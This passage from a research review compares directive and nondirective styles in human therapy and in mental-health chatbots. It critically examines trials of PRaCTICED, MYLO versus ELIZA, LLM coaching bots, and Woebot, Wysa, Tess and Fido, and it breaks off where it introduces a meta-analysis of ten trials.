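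Adjusting for researchers' allegiance can also overcorrect. Researchers may believe in CBT because they have seen it work, in which case the adjustment removes a real advantage along with the bias. Excluding weak comparison groups can cause problems too. *Do all psychological treatments really work the same in posttraumatic stress disorder?* criticises a meta-analysis for leaving out most trials of supportive therapy, the treatment most commonly offered to British primary care patients with the disorder. If ordinary supportive therapy is closer to the weak version used in some comparison groups than to the version given by carefully trained therapists, patients choosing between real services may need to know how well the weak version works.

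The same uncertainty affects well-known 2012 estimates of why depressed people improve. National Elf Service's *Non-directive supportive therapy is effective for adult depression, according to new meta-analysis* reports that 33.3% of the improvement would have happened without therapy, 49.6% came from what supportive therapy provides, and 17.1% came from the specific techniques of other therapies. But the 17.1% comes from the same gap that vanished after adjustment for allegiance, so the true share could be close to zero.

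For depression, a well-trained nondirective therapist probably gets results close to those of a CBT therapist by the end of treatment, but it is less certain whether those results last.

### The PRaCTICED trial

The best single test is the PRaCTICED trial, which compared the two therapies fairly. Barkham, Saxon and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of person-centred experiential therapy vs. cognitive behavioural therapy*, randomly assigned 510 adults with moderate or severe depression in Sheffield's public therapy service to one of these therapies for up to 20 sessions. Counsellors could take part only after expert trainers had assessed their recorded sessions, and the CBT therapists had refresher training.

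The trial tested whether the person-centred therapy was "non-inferior" to CBT, meaning not worse by a margin that matters. The researchers set that margin at 2 points on the PHQ-9 because staff regarded any smaller difference as clinically unimportant.

Six months after randomisation, scores had fallen by about 6 points in both groups. After adjustment, the person-centred group was 0.35 points better off (confidence interval from 1.53 points better to 0.84 points worse), so person-centred therapy passed the test. It failed at 12 months, when the CBT group was 1.73 points better off (0.26 to 3.19; *d* = 0.27). Among patients who had attended at least four sessions, CBT's advantage was 2.05 points, and further analysis of these patients suggested that it was limited to those with severe depression.

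Patients waited 12 to 13 weeks on average for their first session, so the six-month assessment came about three months into therapy, when some of them were probably still attending. The 12-month result is therefore a better guide to lasting effects. It fits Beck's prediction that people who learn a technique stay better afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the technique was the reason. It was also a secondary outcome, and most of the other measures at 12 months favoured CBT but were not significant in the main analysis.

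Researchers' allegiance to CBT is unlikely to explain its later lead. People outside the main research group analysed the main results without knowing which therapy was which. The trial was funded by the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), a professional body for counsellors, whose announcement, *Person centred experiential therapy is as effective as CBT*, leads with the six-month finding. Any preference among those involved was probably for counselling. However, a small difference in how well the therapies were delivered may have helped CBT. The sampled counselling sessions averaged 39.4, just below the pass mark of 40, while the CBT sessions averaged 40.9 on a different scale with a pass mark of 36.

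Barkham and colleagues also counted patients whose depression had reliably worsened. At six months, this included 4 patients in the person-centred group and 8 in the CBT group. At 12 months, it included 6 and 1, respectively. These numbers are too small to show that either style is safer. The other outcomes covered symptoms, functioning, quality of life, satisfaction and costs, so the trial doesn't show which therapy made people more dependent or replaced more of their own account of the problem.

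The person-centred therapy was also not purely nondirective. It borrowed techniques from emotion-focused therapy, in which the therapist works more actively with the client's feelings than Rogers did. In the terms used for chatbots, it was low in content directiveness and moderate in process directiveness. Duffy and colleagues found signs that this combination is better than plain listening. Humanistic therapies with an experiential, process-guiding component did slightly better than their comparators (*g* = 0.11), while person-centred and brief supportive therapies did slightly worse than theirs, though the difference just missed significance (*p* = .054). Researcher allegiance could have affected this result too, because in two of the trials, researchers who expected an experiential therapy to do better had compared it with client-centred therapy.

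### Clients who resist direction

The average difference in outcomes between directive and nondirective therapy could be near zero even if some people do better with direction and others do worse. The leading candidate for predicting who does better is reactance, the tendency to push back against a threat to one's freedom.

Beutler, Harwood and colleagues (2011), in *Resistance/Reactance Level*, pooled 12 sets of results covering 1,102 patients. Highly resistant patients did better with less directive treatment, and less resistant patients did better with more directive treatment, with an effect size of 0.82. This effect size measures the benefit of matching style to patient, so it isn't comparable to the −0.21 above. A later update, *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level*, reports 0.79 from 13 studies and 1,208 patients. It is hardly an independent replication, because it has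 only one more study and 106 more patients than the first review.

An effect of 0.8 would be remarkable in a field where whole therapies differ by 0.2, and there are good reasons to doubt it:

- More than half the patients (586 of 1,102) come from three papers by the same two researchers, based on Project MATCH, a large trial of alcohol treatment. Some patients may have been counted more than once, and people being treated for drinking may respond to direction differently from people with depression.
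- In 8 of the 12 sets of results, the reviewers inferred directiveness from the type of therapy instead of measuring what therapists did. In two, they inferred resistance from a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder.
- The published interval, 0.81 to 0.86, is too narrow to be right. Even a simple comparison of two equal groups totalling 1,102 people would give roughly 0.70 to 0.94, and the individual results range from 0.14 to 1.40.
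- Beutler had advocated this kind of matching for years and was an author of five of the studies. Allegiance can affect reviews as well as trials.

The direction of the effect is still plausible. *Intake Characteristics as Predictors of Psychotherapy Outcome in a Practice Research Network* notes that there is no conclusive evidence that reactance alone predicts how therapy turns out, so the case depends on the match between a therapist's directiveness and a client's reactance. The best test would measure reactance and then randomly assign people to a directive or nondirective version of the same treatment.

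A recent experiment came close to this design, although it measured narcissistic traits and involved no therapy. In *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters*, Besser and Zeigler-Hill (2026) had 972 adults in Israel read one of two therapist replies to the same clinical scenario. The directive, challenging reply produced more resistance and less willingness to continue than the validating one. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, narcissistic traits did not change the size of this effect. Perhaps most people dislike being challenged early on, regardless of personality. But the validating reply was also more respectful, so readers may have been reacting more to its tone than to the lack of direction.

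### What carries over to chatbots

If the two styles differ by a *d* of 0.2 or less after up to 20 sessions with trained therapists, two styles of the same chatbot are unlikely to differ by much more. A trial needs about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2, and more if people drop out. A small chatbot trial that finds no difference is therefore weak evidence that the styles work equally well.

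It is less clear which human results a listening chatbot should be compared with. No chatbot could meet Braun and colleagues' bona fide criteria, which require a trained therapist in the room. A chatbot that only validates may be closer to the thin supportive therapy given to weak control groups than to the counselling in PRaCTICED, where trained counsellors worked actively with people's emotions. If so, the larger gap of about −0.27 might be the better guide. A CBT chatbot is also a reduced version of the original therapy, but a worksheet is probably easier to reproduce on a phone than a relationship with a therapist.

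Some of the therapeutic relationship may also carry over to chatbots. Fluckiger (2018) found that a better working alliance correlated with better outcomes almost equally in face-to-face therapy (.278) and internet-based therapy (.275), so the alliance seems to matter even when people aren't in the same room. But internet-based therapy usually still involves a human therapist, and people who are already improving may rate the alliance more highly, so the correlation doesn't show that a program's warmth would help anyone.

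The reactance findings are harder to apply to chatbots, because matching the style to the client depends on noticing resistance. Beutler and colleagues describe Ray, a cocaine user sent to therapy by his lawyer, who sat in sullen silence for two sessions and did his homework wrong on purpose. A therapist can notice this and become less directive. A chatbot can detect a "yes, but" in a message, and an app can record that someone hasn't done an exercise, but neither can determine whether a user stopped replying because she was offended or because she was interrupted.

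A chatbot has the advantage of being able to ask people which style they want and switch at once. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (2018) pooled 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients. Those who got what they preferred were less likely to drop out (odds ratio 1.79) and had somewhat better outcomes (*d* = 0.28). PRaCTICED couldn't test this because it admitted only people without a strong preference. Preference is an imperfect guide, though, because people sometimes like the style that teaches them less.

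Ray also had a reason to keep attending sessions. A chatbot user who feels lectured can close the app for good without cancelling an appointment or disappointing anyone. In a chatbot trial, reactance may therefore appear mainly as dropout. If researchers analyse only the users who stay, a directive chatbot could look better than it is, because they will have left out the users it annoyed.

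## Experiments that vary the chatbot's style

Researchers have rarely assigned people at random to chatbots that differ in how directive they are. The longest series of such trials compares MYLO with ELIZA. Neither program gives advice, so these trials test whether directing a person's attention helps. Experiments with language models have since tested the effects of advice, though mostly on people who weren't looking for help with depression or anxiety.

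### How ELIZA and MYLO produce their replies

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitates a client-centred therapist. The program looks for a keyword in the user's sentence, swaps the pronouns ("my" becomes "your"), and fits part of the sentence into a template for that keyword. If it finds no keyword, it uses a stock remark such as "Please go on."

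*Manage Your Life Online* (Bird, Mansell and colleagues, 2018) reprints part of Weizenbaum's sample conversation with ELIZA. The user hopes to learn to get along with her mother, and ELIZA asks to hear more about her family. When she writes that her mother takes care of her, ELIZA asks who else in her family does. She answers "My father," and it replies "Your father?" Weizenbaum's script lists these three replies together, and the program uses the next one each time "my" comes before a word for a relative.

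These rules can't distinguish the user's own opinions from those she reports. When the user mentions that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time, ELIZA replies, "I am sorry to hear that you are depressed," because it matches "I'm" and "depressed" and ignores "he says". So even a program that mostly rearranges the user's words can impose a framing, in this case the boyfriend's. The user accepts it, although she changes "depressed" to "unhappy".

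Warren Mansell, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed MYLO. It also responds to key terms, but its questions come from the method of levels, which is based on perceptual control theory. This theory attributes distress to conflicts between a person's goals. Asking why something matters should shift the user's attention from the feeling to the goals behind it, which the user may then find a way to reconcile.

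Bird and colleagues print a MYLO conversation in which a user writes that their mother is ill and that they feel sad and frustrated. MYLO picks out "sad" and asks how that is right now. The user says they feel helpless, and MYLO asks why this is important. The user answers that they feel they should always help their family but know they can't help with this illness. After two questions, the user has identified a conflict in the theory's sense. MYLO proposed nothing, but it did choose to ask about "sad" rather than "frustrated".

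In *Agents of change*, Gaffney, Mansell and Tai (2020) asked 15 MYLO users to reread their longest conversation and pick two of the chatbot's questions that had helped and two that hadn't. Users tended to pick as helpful the questions that used one of their own phrases, such as "vicious circle", or asked what made something important. They tended to dislike requests just to write a few more sentences, which steer attention least. But questions that steer attention more can also be unhelpful. One, about what was running through the back of the user's mind, was picked four times as helpful and four times as unhelpful, and five people said that an unhelpful question had been too emotionally intense.

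Two of the questions that users found helpful offered interpretations as well as steering attention. In one, MYLO told the user that they seemed to be saying negative things about themselves, and in the other, that something sounded like a sign of progress. MYLO is therefore low in content directiveness but not free of it.

### Three trials of MYLO against ELIZA

All three trials had much the same design. People chose a problem that was bothering them, rated how distressing it was from 0 to 10, and discussed it once with either MYLO or ELIZA. They rated it again immediately afterwards and two weeks later.

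*Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)* (2014) was the first experiment, a pilot with 48 students by Hannah Gaffney and others. Distress fell in both groups, but the MYLO users found their program more helpful than the other group did and reported that their problem was closer to being resolved. Bird and colleagues put the pilot's difference in distress at a *d* of 0.31 in MYLO's favour, which could easily be due to chance in a sample that small.

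Bird and colleagues then ran a larger trial online. Of the 213 people who completed the first questionnaire, 171 went on to random assignment, most of them students. Bennion, Hardy and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with 112 older adults in *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving*. The participants came from the University of the Third Age, an organisation for retired people who want to keep learning, and none had a current diagnosis of a mental disorder. In the table, MYLO's figure comes first.

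| | Bird and colleagues | Bennion and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People randomised | 85 and 86 | 59 and 53 |
| Average minutes of use | 13 and 5 | 24 and 15 |
| Distress before | 6.42 and 6.34 | 6.17 and 6.02 |
| Distress straight after | 5.12 and 5.47 | 3.68 and 4.45 |
| Distress two weeks later | 3.07 and 3.82 | 3.21 and 4.23 |
| Problem resolution | Higher with MYLO straight after, but no overall difference | 3.77 and 3.04 at two weeks, not significant |
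| Helpfulness | Higher with MYLO | 3.23 and 1.91 at two weeks |
| People who gave ratings at two weeks | 32 and 35 | 47 and 47 |

Bennion and colleagues found the clearest difference in distress, at two weeks. The mean scores of 4.23 and 3.21 differed by 1.02 points. The standard deviations were 2.23 for MYLO and 2.67 for ELIZA (pooled 2.46), so *d* is about 0.41, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.82, which only just excludes zero. The study compared the groups at three points in time, and the *p* of .05 at two weeks would not remain significant after a standard correction for three tests. The two groups hardly differed on a general questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress.

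Among the people who stayed in the trial by Bird and colleagues, the difference at two weeks works out to a *d* of 0.31, the same as in the pilot, but 61% of participants had dropped out by then. When Bird and colleagues replaced each missing rating with the person's last one, the difference shrank to about 0.18 and was not significant.

All three trials therefore favour MYLO, but none is convincing alone. The average *d* in the two larger trials is about 0.3, and a trial would need around 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Researcher allegiance probably doesn't explain the pattern, because Mansell was an author of both student trials but not of Bennion and colleagues' trial, which found the largest difference.

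Even if the difference is real, something other than MYLO's way of steering attention may have caused it. ELIZA's method dates from 1966, and users may give up on a conversation in either style if a reply misses the point. MYLO users also spent longer on their problem, perhaps because the questions were good, but the extra time may itself have helped. A fairer test would compare the two styles in programs that interpret users' messages equally well, which language models now make possible.

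The low helpfulness ratings are a reason to doubt how much either program did to reduce distress. In Bennion and colleagues' trial, distress among ELIZA users fell from 6.02 to 4.23, yet they rated the program's helpfulness at 1.91 out of 10. MYLO users rated theirs at 3.23. People joined the trials because something was upsetting them at the time, and many such problems ease within two weeks. No trial had a group that used neither program, so we can't tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway. Time passing is a less likely explanation for the drop straight after the session, but people who have just spent 20 minutes on a problem for a researcher may feel they ought to report some progress.

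These trials provide a little evidence about people with more serious symptoms. In a further analysis, Bird and colleagues found that about a third of their sample met the questionnaire's criteria for moderate depression and two thirds for moderate anxiety. These people improved more than the others, as people with high starting scores usually do, but did equally well with either program.

### A directive and a nondirective coach

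Terblanche and Brown's comparison of two workplace coaches comes closer to testing the effect of advice, because the coaches ran on the same platform and only a short section of the prompt differed. The users were British graduates aged 25 to 45 in full-time jobs, and about nine in ten used AI tools every week. Each user had one session of 5 to 15 minutes with one coach, then answered a questionnaire on a scale of 1 to 5.

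| Measure | Directive | Nondirective | *d* | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on goals | 4.03 | 3.63 | 0.59 | .01 |
| Agreement on tasks | 3.84 | 3.59 | 0.31 | .05 |
| Bond | 3.07 | 2.96 | 0.13 | .43 |
| Expected usefulness | 3.83 | 3.53 | 0.38 | .02 |
| Goal attainment | 3.80 | 3.57 | 0.28 | .08 |

The directive coach scored higher on agreement about goals and tasks, and users expected it to be more useful. Their bond with it was about as weak as with the coach that mainly listened and asked questions. The goal attainment score mostly reflects how confident users felt, because they answered those questions minutes after the session, too soon to have made much progress.

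The eight professional coaches who tried both chatbots beforehand preferred the nondirective one. One of them thought the choice depended on the purpose, with the directive chatbot suited to "ready answers" and the nondirective one to "soul searching". The users had a practical goal and a few minutes to spend on it, which favours ready answers.

The result for goals is the strongest in the study. Terblanche and Brown compared the coaches on 12 outcomes, and with that many tests, one or two results with *p* near .05 could easily be chance. The difference on goals is too large to dismiss as chance. A simple test on the published averages gives a *p* below .001, which is lower than the paper reports.

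The meaning of the higher score is less clear. A user who agrees that she and the chatbot share a goal may have found that it understood what she wanted, or she may have adopted a goal it suggested. The first would be good coaching and the second could be an imposed framing, but both would get the same score on the questionnaire. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask users to write down their goals before the session and compare these with their goals afterward.

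The study also has weaknesses in its design:

- Terblanche and Brown did not assign people at random. They opened the directive coach to participants on 13 August 2025 and the nondirective one on 14 August, and barred the first group from the second day. The people who respond first to an invitation may be keener than those who respond a day later.
- They analysed only people who completed all four stages of the session. Anyone who felt lectured by the directive coach and left, or got tired of the nondirective coach's questions, is missing from the results. The nondirective sessions were also longer, with about 30 messages on average against 24.
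- The prompts limited discussion of therapeutic issues, and nobody measured distress or dependence. A single session couldn't have shown whether people came to rely on the coach.

Terblanche and Brown also looked at whether personality traits predicted which style people preferred. More conscientious people and more extraverted people favoured the directive coach more strongly on expected usefulness and agreement on tasks. On agreement about goals, people more open to experience favoured it more strongly, but more extraverted people favoured it less strongly.

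Testing five traits against 12 outcomes would make 60 tests, and about three would be significant by chance. Terblanche and Brown report six significant results, too few to justify their recommendation that organisations match employees to a coaching style by personality. They didn't measure reactance, the trait with the most support in research on human therapists.

### Suggestions, validation and feedback

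A coaching style combines many features, and some experiments change only one of them. The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies of 1,233 people, run with Durham University. The researchers compared comforting messages written by people with messages from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about everyday upsets, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house. Participants weren't told whether a person or a chatbot had written each message.

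In situations involving anger or fear, people found the chatbots' messages more supportive than human-written ones, while for sadness the two worked equally well. To find out why, the researchers added or removed validation, such as a line saying that the sadness is understandable, but this did not change how helpful the messages were. People did feel better after messages with a practical suggestion (a breathing technique, a step-by-step way to see the event differently or a next step to take), whether a person or a chatbot had written them.

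This is the most direct evidence that advice helps people feel better in the moment, but the individual tests were fairly small. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, which reports four studies and is apparently an earlier version of the same work, tested validation on 196 people and practical suggestions on 188.

The format also puts a nondirective style at a disadvantage. A suggestion can help in a single message, but an open question helps only if the person answers and the conversation continues. Validation is a small part of what Rogers or a method of levels practitioner would do. Because the researchers supplied the situations, they could be fairly sure the advice would fit. A breathing exercise suits nearly anyone who is angry about a dirty kitchen, but someone whose anger at a flatmate is really about feeling unwelcome at home might need a few questions first.

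Besser and Zeigler-Hill's experiment on therapists' replies tested a different part of directiveness from the Manchester experiment, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In Heron's terms, the Manchester suggestions were prescribing, while the directive and challenging reply that put Besser and Zeigler-Hill's readers off was confronting. People may welcome being told what they could do and still dislike being told that they are wrong. If so, an average result for "directive" chatbots will depend heavily on how much they prescribe and how much they confront.

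In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of help by randomly assigning 543 people to one of five chatbots. Each chatbot helped people set a personal goal, such as running a marathon, and make an if-then plan for acting on it. The simplest worked like a form, with one message about good goals and another about good plans. The second used a fixed script to lead people through the process in steps, which Schimpf and colleagues call guidance. The third added suggestions to this guidance, with a language model generating three examples tailored to the person at each step. The fourth replaced the suggestions with feedback, in which the model pointed out what was missing, prompted the person to add it, and didn't move on until they had. The fifth combined guidance, suggestions and feedback.

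| Chatbot | Goal specificity (0–4) | Plan quality (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

Guidance improved goals and plans, and feedback improved them further. Adding suggestions to guidance made no difference. The feedback chatbot had instructions to give no examples or suggestions, so it was high in process directiveness and low in content directiveness, yet it produced much better plans than the chatbot that supplied ideas. Part of this gain came from the scoring method, because raters gave points for the same things the feedback chatbot kept asking for, such as a clear date and a measurable result.

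People who used the more elaborate chatbots were less committed to their goals. The paper reports the overall difference in commitment between the fullest chatbot and the form as −0.10 in the main text, which is not significant (*p* = .127), but as −0.24 in an appendix, which is significant (*p* = .005). The appendix figure is probably right, because the group averages differ by 0.26 (a *d* of about 0.4). Intention to act was also lower, by a *d* of about 0.5.

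Schimpf and colleagues offer several explanations for the lower commitment. The chatbot may have made people feel that the goal was no longer entirely theirs, as self-determination theory would predict, or it may have provoked reactance. Or people may have realised how much work a marathon would be once they had to choose a date and a place, in which case lower commitment could be a sign of better judgement. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers didn't follow people up to see who acted on their plans. It is also easier to intend to carry out a vague plan than a demanding one.

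Commitment was about as low with the chatbot that gave feedback but no suggestions (3.96) as with the one that gave suggestions (3.93), so resentment at being given ideas probably doesn't explain the low commitment by itself. The similar scores fit the explanation that people became more realistic. They could also mean that a chatbot that keeps asking for details feels controlling even when all the ideas come from the user. Designers who want to protect autonomy may therefore need to limit how much a chatbot steers the process, as well as how much it advises.

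### Two ways of comforting people with the same model

No trial seems to have randomly assigned people with clinical symptoms to two styles of the same language model, though an unpublished one may exist. The closest study is Wang's *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (2026), which included 380 adults in Guangzhou, China. Participants described a recent upsetting event, under instructions that excluded trauma, bereavement and crises. They then exchanged three messages each way with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which ran under one of two system prompts.

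Both prompts instructed the model to acknowledge the person's feelings. One then instructed it to invite the person to consider another interpretation, help them choose a coping step, and emphasize the person's own ability to cope. The other instructed it to soothe and reassure the person, emphasize that it would always be available, and encourage them to come back for comfort. A few minutes later, all participants read about a new setback and, without using the chatbot, wrote down how they would deal with it.

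Both styles brought the same relief during the conversation. Afterwards, people who had practised coping recovered better from the second setback than people who had received reassurance. Raters who didn't know which chatbot each person had used also judged their plans for handling the setback slightly better. People who had received reassurance felt they needed the AI more to get similar relief, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and intended to rely on it more (0.63 points).

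The prompts made some of these results likely. A chatbot that tells people to come back will probably increase their intention to do so. The raters gave credit for reinterpreting the event and choosing a practical step, both of which the other chatbot had just demonstrated. The recovery result is harder to explain by the prompts, although it relies on people's own ratings of their mood. Wang also points out that intentions after three messages are not emotional dependence, which would take repeated use to develop and to measure.

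Wang's experiment is better evidence on the difference between teaching a skill and offering comfort than on the difference between directive and nondirective styles. The coping chatbot was directive in steering people towards a new interpretation, but it let them choose which step to take. The reassuring chatbot gave no exercises, but it offered reassurance, which Rogers had ruled out, and told people to keep coming back, which he never did. The two chatbots would have looked equally good if judged only by a mood rating at the end of a session, so a comparison of styles needs other measures too.

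## Trials of scripted CBT chatbots such as Woebot and Wysa

Woebot and Wysa are the best-known chatbots that teach CBT. Their trials followed people for weeks and measured depression and anxiety with standard questionnaires, which most of the experiments on style did not do. The trials compared a mostly directive chatbot with a book, a waiting list, ordinary care or a therapist, and none compared two styles of chatbot.

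### A session with each app

Woebot held short conversations, lasting from 90 seconds to 10 minutes. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, describe the version they tested, which worked roughly like this:

1. Every day or two, Woebot sent a message to start a conversation. The user could ignore it.
2. Woebot asked what was going on in the user's world and how they felt, and the user chose a word or an emoji for their mood. This step was nondirective.
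3. Woebot responded to the mood, for example with "I'm so sorry you're feeling lonely." If the user was anxious, it offered help with whatever was causing the anxiety, and the user could turn the offer down.
4. Woebot taught an idea from CBT, using a short video or a word game about thinking errors. This was the most directive step, because the program chose both the lesson and the label for the user's thinking.
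5. Woebot followed up on earlier activities, including a personal goal that the user had set. Once a week, it sent a graph of the user's moods with a short written summary.

The summary could also steer the user a little. In one example, Woebot tells the user that "you tend to become tired after periods of anxiety." The pattern may be real, but Woebot doesn't ask whether the user agrees.

Woebot's users could type freely at some points, but everyone went through the same decision tree. When a user objected to a lesson, Woebot could respond sensibly only if its writers had prepared a reply to that objection. A later version for teenagers checked that users had understood and wanted to go on before moving to the next step.

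Wysa's sessions are less fixed. According to *Effectiveness of a Mental Health Chatbot for People With Chronic Diseases* (MacNeill, Doucet and Luke, 2024), people use it when they need it and reply by typing or choosing from set answers. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* (Im and Woo, 2025) gives an illustrative exchange in which Wysa suggests a small activity that might make the user feel better. The user decides to walk every morning and, when Wysa asks what time, says 7 o'clock. Wysa then proposes recording the user's feelings the next day. The app also sends reminders, regular check-ins and a weekly report.

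In this exchange, Wysa has the user plan an activity and sets when to review it, but the user chooses the activity and the time. This gives the user more control over content than Woebot's lessons on thinking errors did. Wysa is still directive overall, because it steers people towards exercises its designers wrote in advance.

Woebot Health shut down the Woebot app on 30 June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of getting approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Wysa is still running. *Exploring the Role of App Features in Providing Continuity of Care* describes Wysa as offering "guided listening" alongside exercises for anxiety, depression, anger and sleep. Users can also subscribe to sessions with a human helper, who answers messages between sessions, usually within a day. Results from ordinary Wysa users may therefore include the effects of human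 help, but MacNeill and colleagues removed the human helper option from the version they tested.

### Woebot's trials

Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited 70 students aged 18 to 28 who said they had symptoms of depression or anxiety. They randomly assigned 34 to Woebot and 36 to an e-book about depression in college students from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Two weeks later, the Woebot group averaged 11.1 on the PHQ-9 and the e-book group 13.7 (*d* = 0.44). Anxiety did not differ between the groups, with GAD-7 averages of 17.4 for Woebot and 16.8 for the e-book, both still in the severe range.

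The e-book was a weak comparison because it contained no CBT exercises, sent no reminders and gave students little reason to return to it. Only 13 people in that group wrote comments detailed enough to suggest that they had read it. Dropout was 31% in the e-book group and 9% in the Woebot group. The researchers estimated the missing scores statistically, which works only if the people who left were similar to those who stayed. They did no later follow-up, so they couldn't test Beck's prediction that people who learn a skill stay better.

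The results for individual symptoms don't clearly support Beck's theory either. If Woebot worked by changing beliefs, feeling bad about oneself should have improved a lot. In the Woebot group it improved by a *d* of 0.40, while being restless or slowed down improved by 2.09. The 2.09 is so much larger than the figures for other symptoms that it may be an error, and single questions answered by about 30 people are unreliable.

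Later trials of Woebot had mixed results. One compared it with usual care in women who had recently given birth. Im and Woo report that depression improved more with Woebot on the PHQ-9 after six weeks, but not on a questionnaire designed for new mothers, and that anxiety did not differ. *Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Adolescents With Depression and Anxiety* describes a pilot with teenagers in which the control group stayed on a waiting list and both groups kept seeing their usual doctor. Hawke, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, put the pilot's difference in depression at a *d* of 0.98 in Woebot's favour. That would be a large effect, but the analysis included only 17 people, so the true value could plausibly be from about 0 to 2.

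In *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, Gleason, Flom and colleagues (2025) compared Woebot with a CBT group led by a clinician. They recruited 141 teenagers who had come to a children's hospital in the southeastern United States for help with depression or anxiety. For four weeks, 71 had access to the teenage version of Woebot and 70 could attend the group, which met online weekly. The researchers tested whether Woebot was non-inferior to the group on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. They set the margin at 2 points, as in the PRaCTICED trial of human therapists.

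Woebot met the trial's criterion for noninferiority. Its users finished 0.67 points better than the CBT group (interval from 2.30 points better to 0.96 worse), and the result held up in several further analyses. But depression fell by only 1.9 points with Woebot and 1.7 points in the group, and both falls are smaller than the margin. Even if the scores of Woebot's users had not changed, their average would have been within 2 points of the group's. The trial had no waiting list for comparison, so we can't tell whether either treatment helped.

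The trial also enrolled only 141 of the 260 people it had planned for, and 40 of them had no complete depression score at the end. The hospital had shortened its usual six-session group to four sessions to match the app, which may have made it easier for the app to do as well as the group. Woebot Health employees co-wrote the paper. Woebot staff had also co-written the 2017 paper, although Stanford collected the questionnaires for that trial.

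### Wysa's trials and its heavier users

MacNeill and colleagues tested Wysa on people with arthritis or diabetes who weren't receiving ongoing treatment from a mental health professional. Of the 68 people they analysed, half used Wysa for four weeks and the other half got nothing. The control group didn't know the study involved an app, so they had no reason to feel disappointed or to put off looking for other help.

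Average depression scores fell from 8.65 to 5.26 with Wysa and from 7.82 to 7.56 without it. The difference in final scores was about *d* = 0.43, close to the result of the first Woebot trial. Anxiety fell only in the Wysa group, and stress did not change in either group. However, the Wysa group knew they were getting help, and the researchers encouraged them to use Wysa at least twice a week, so expectation and attention could account for part of the difference.

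The trial in the British National Health Service (NHS) was less encouraging. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, offered Wysa to patients in London who were waiting for talking therapy. Patients received a link by text message, and the app sent their questionnaire scores to their medical records and could alert staff to safety concerns. Over 12 weeks, depression fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Anxiety fell by 2.32 points with Wysa and 3.71 without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

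This trial was too small to be conclusive. The researchers needed 393 people but randomised 76 and could analyse only 46. After adjustment for starting scores, the interval for depression runs from 2.8 points in Wysa's favour to 3.4 points against it, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. Patients in both groups also averaged nearly six therapy sessions during the trial. Wysa might help people getting no other treatment, as in the Canadian trial, and add little for those also seeing a therapist.

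A 2018 study is often cited as evidence that using Wysa more brings more benefit. Becky Inkster and two employees of the company behind Wysa compared heavier and lighter users among 129 people who had chosen to download the app. *Evaluating the Potential and Pitfalls of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* reports that depression fell in both groups, but more among heavier users (effect size 0.63, *p* = .03). Im and Woo describe this as a dose–response relationship, meaning that more use had a larger effect.

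That description assumes that using the app caused the improvement, but feeling better could also lead people to use the app more. Someone whose mood lifts after starting a new job may have more energy to open Wysa, while someone who is getting worse may give up on it. Heavier users may also be more motivated, and so more likely to exercise or talk to friends. The study counted only people who had filled in the depression questionnaire at least twice, which left out anyone who disliked the app and quit early. Im and Woo themselves gave the study 10 out of 20 on a checklist of research quality. To find out whether more use helps, researchers would have to randomly encourage some users to open the app more often.

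### Tess and Fido

Im and Woo report a trial in which 75 university students either used Tess, a text-message chatbot, or read an e-book for two to four weeks. The Tess users ended up less depressed (*d* = 0.68) and less anxious than the e-book readers, and almost nobody dropped out. As with Woebot, the control group received information about mental health rather than the same skills taught in a different way.

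In *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, Karkosz, Szymański and colleagues (2024) tested the Polish chatbot Fido against a tougher comparison, a CBT workbook. They assigned 81 young adults with mild symptoms to Fido or to chapters from *Mind Over Mood*, which Padesky co-wrote. Fido helps users separate an event from their beliefs about it and from the consequences, then uses Socratic questions to challenge thinking errors. The workbook covers similar material with written exercises.

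Both groups improved, and neither improved significantly more than the other. PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.3 points with Fido and 2.8 points with the workbook, and the improvements lasted for at least a month. The groups also did equally well on a test of what they had learned. Participants spent an average of 79 minutes with Fido and 118 with the workbook, and Karkosz and colleagues count Fido's shorter time as an advantage. The researchers had developed Fido and expected it to do better than the workbook, so allegiance is unlikely to explain the lack of a difference. However, a trial of this size could easily miss a difference smaller than a *d* of about 0.65.

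### Ten trials combined

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,301 people. They include Fitzpatrick and colleagues' trial, the trial with new mothers and the Fido trial, but no trial of Wysa or Tess. A negative *d* means chatbot users had fewer symptoms than the control group.

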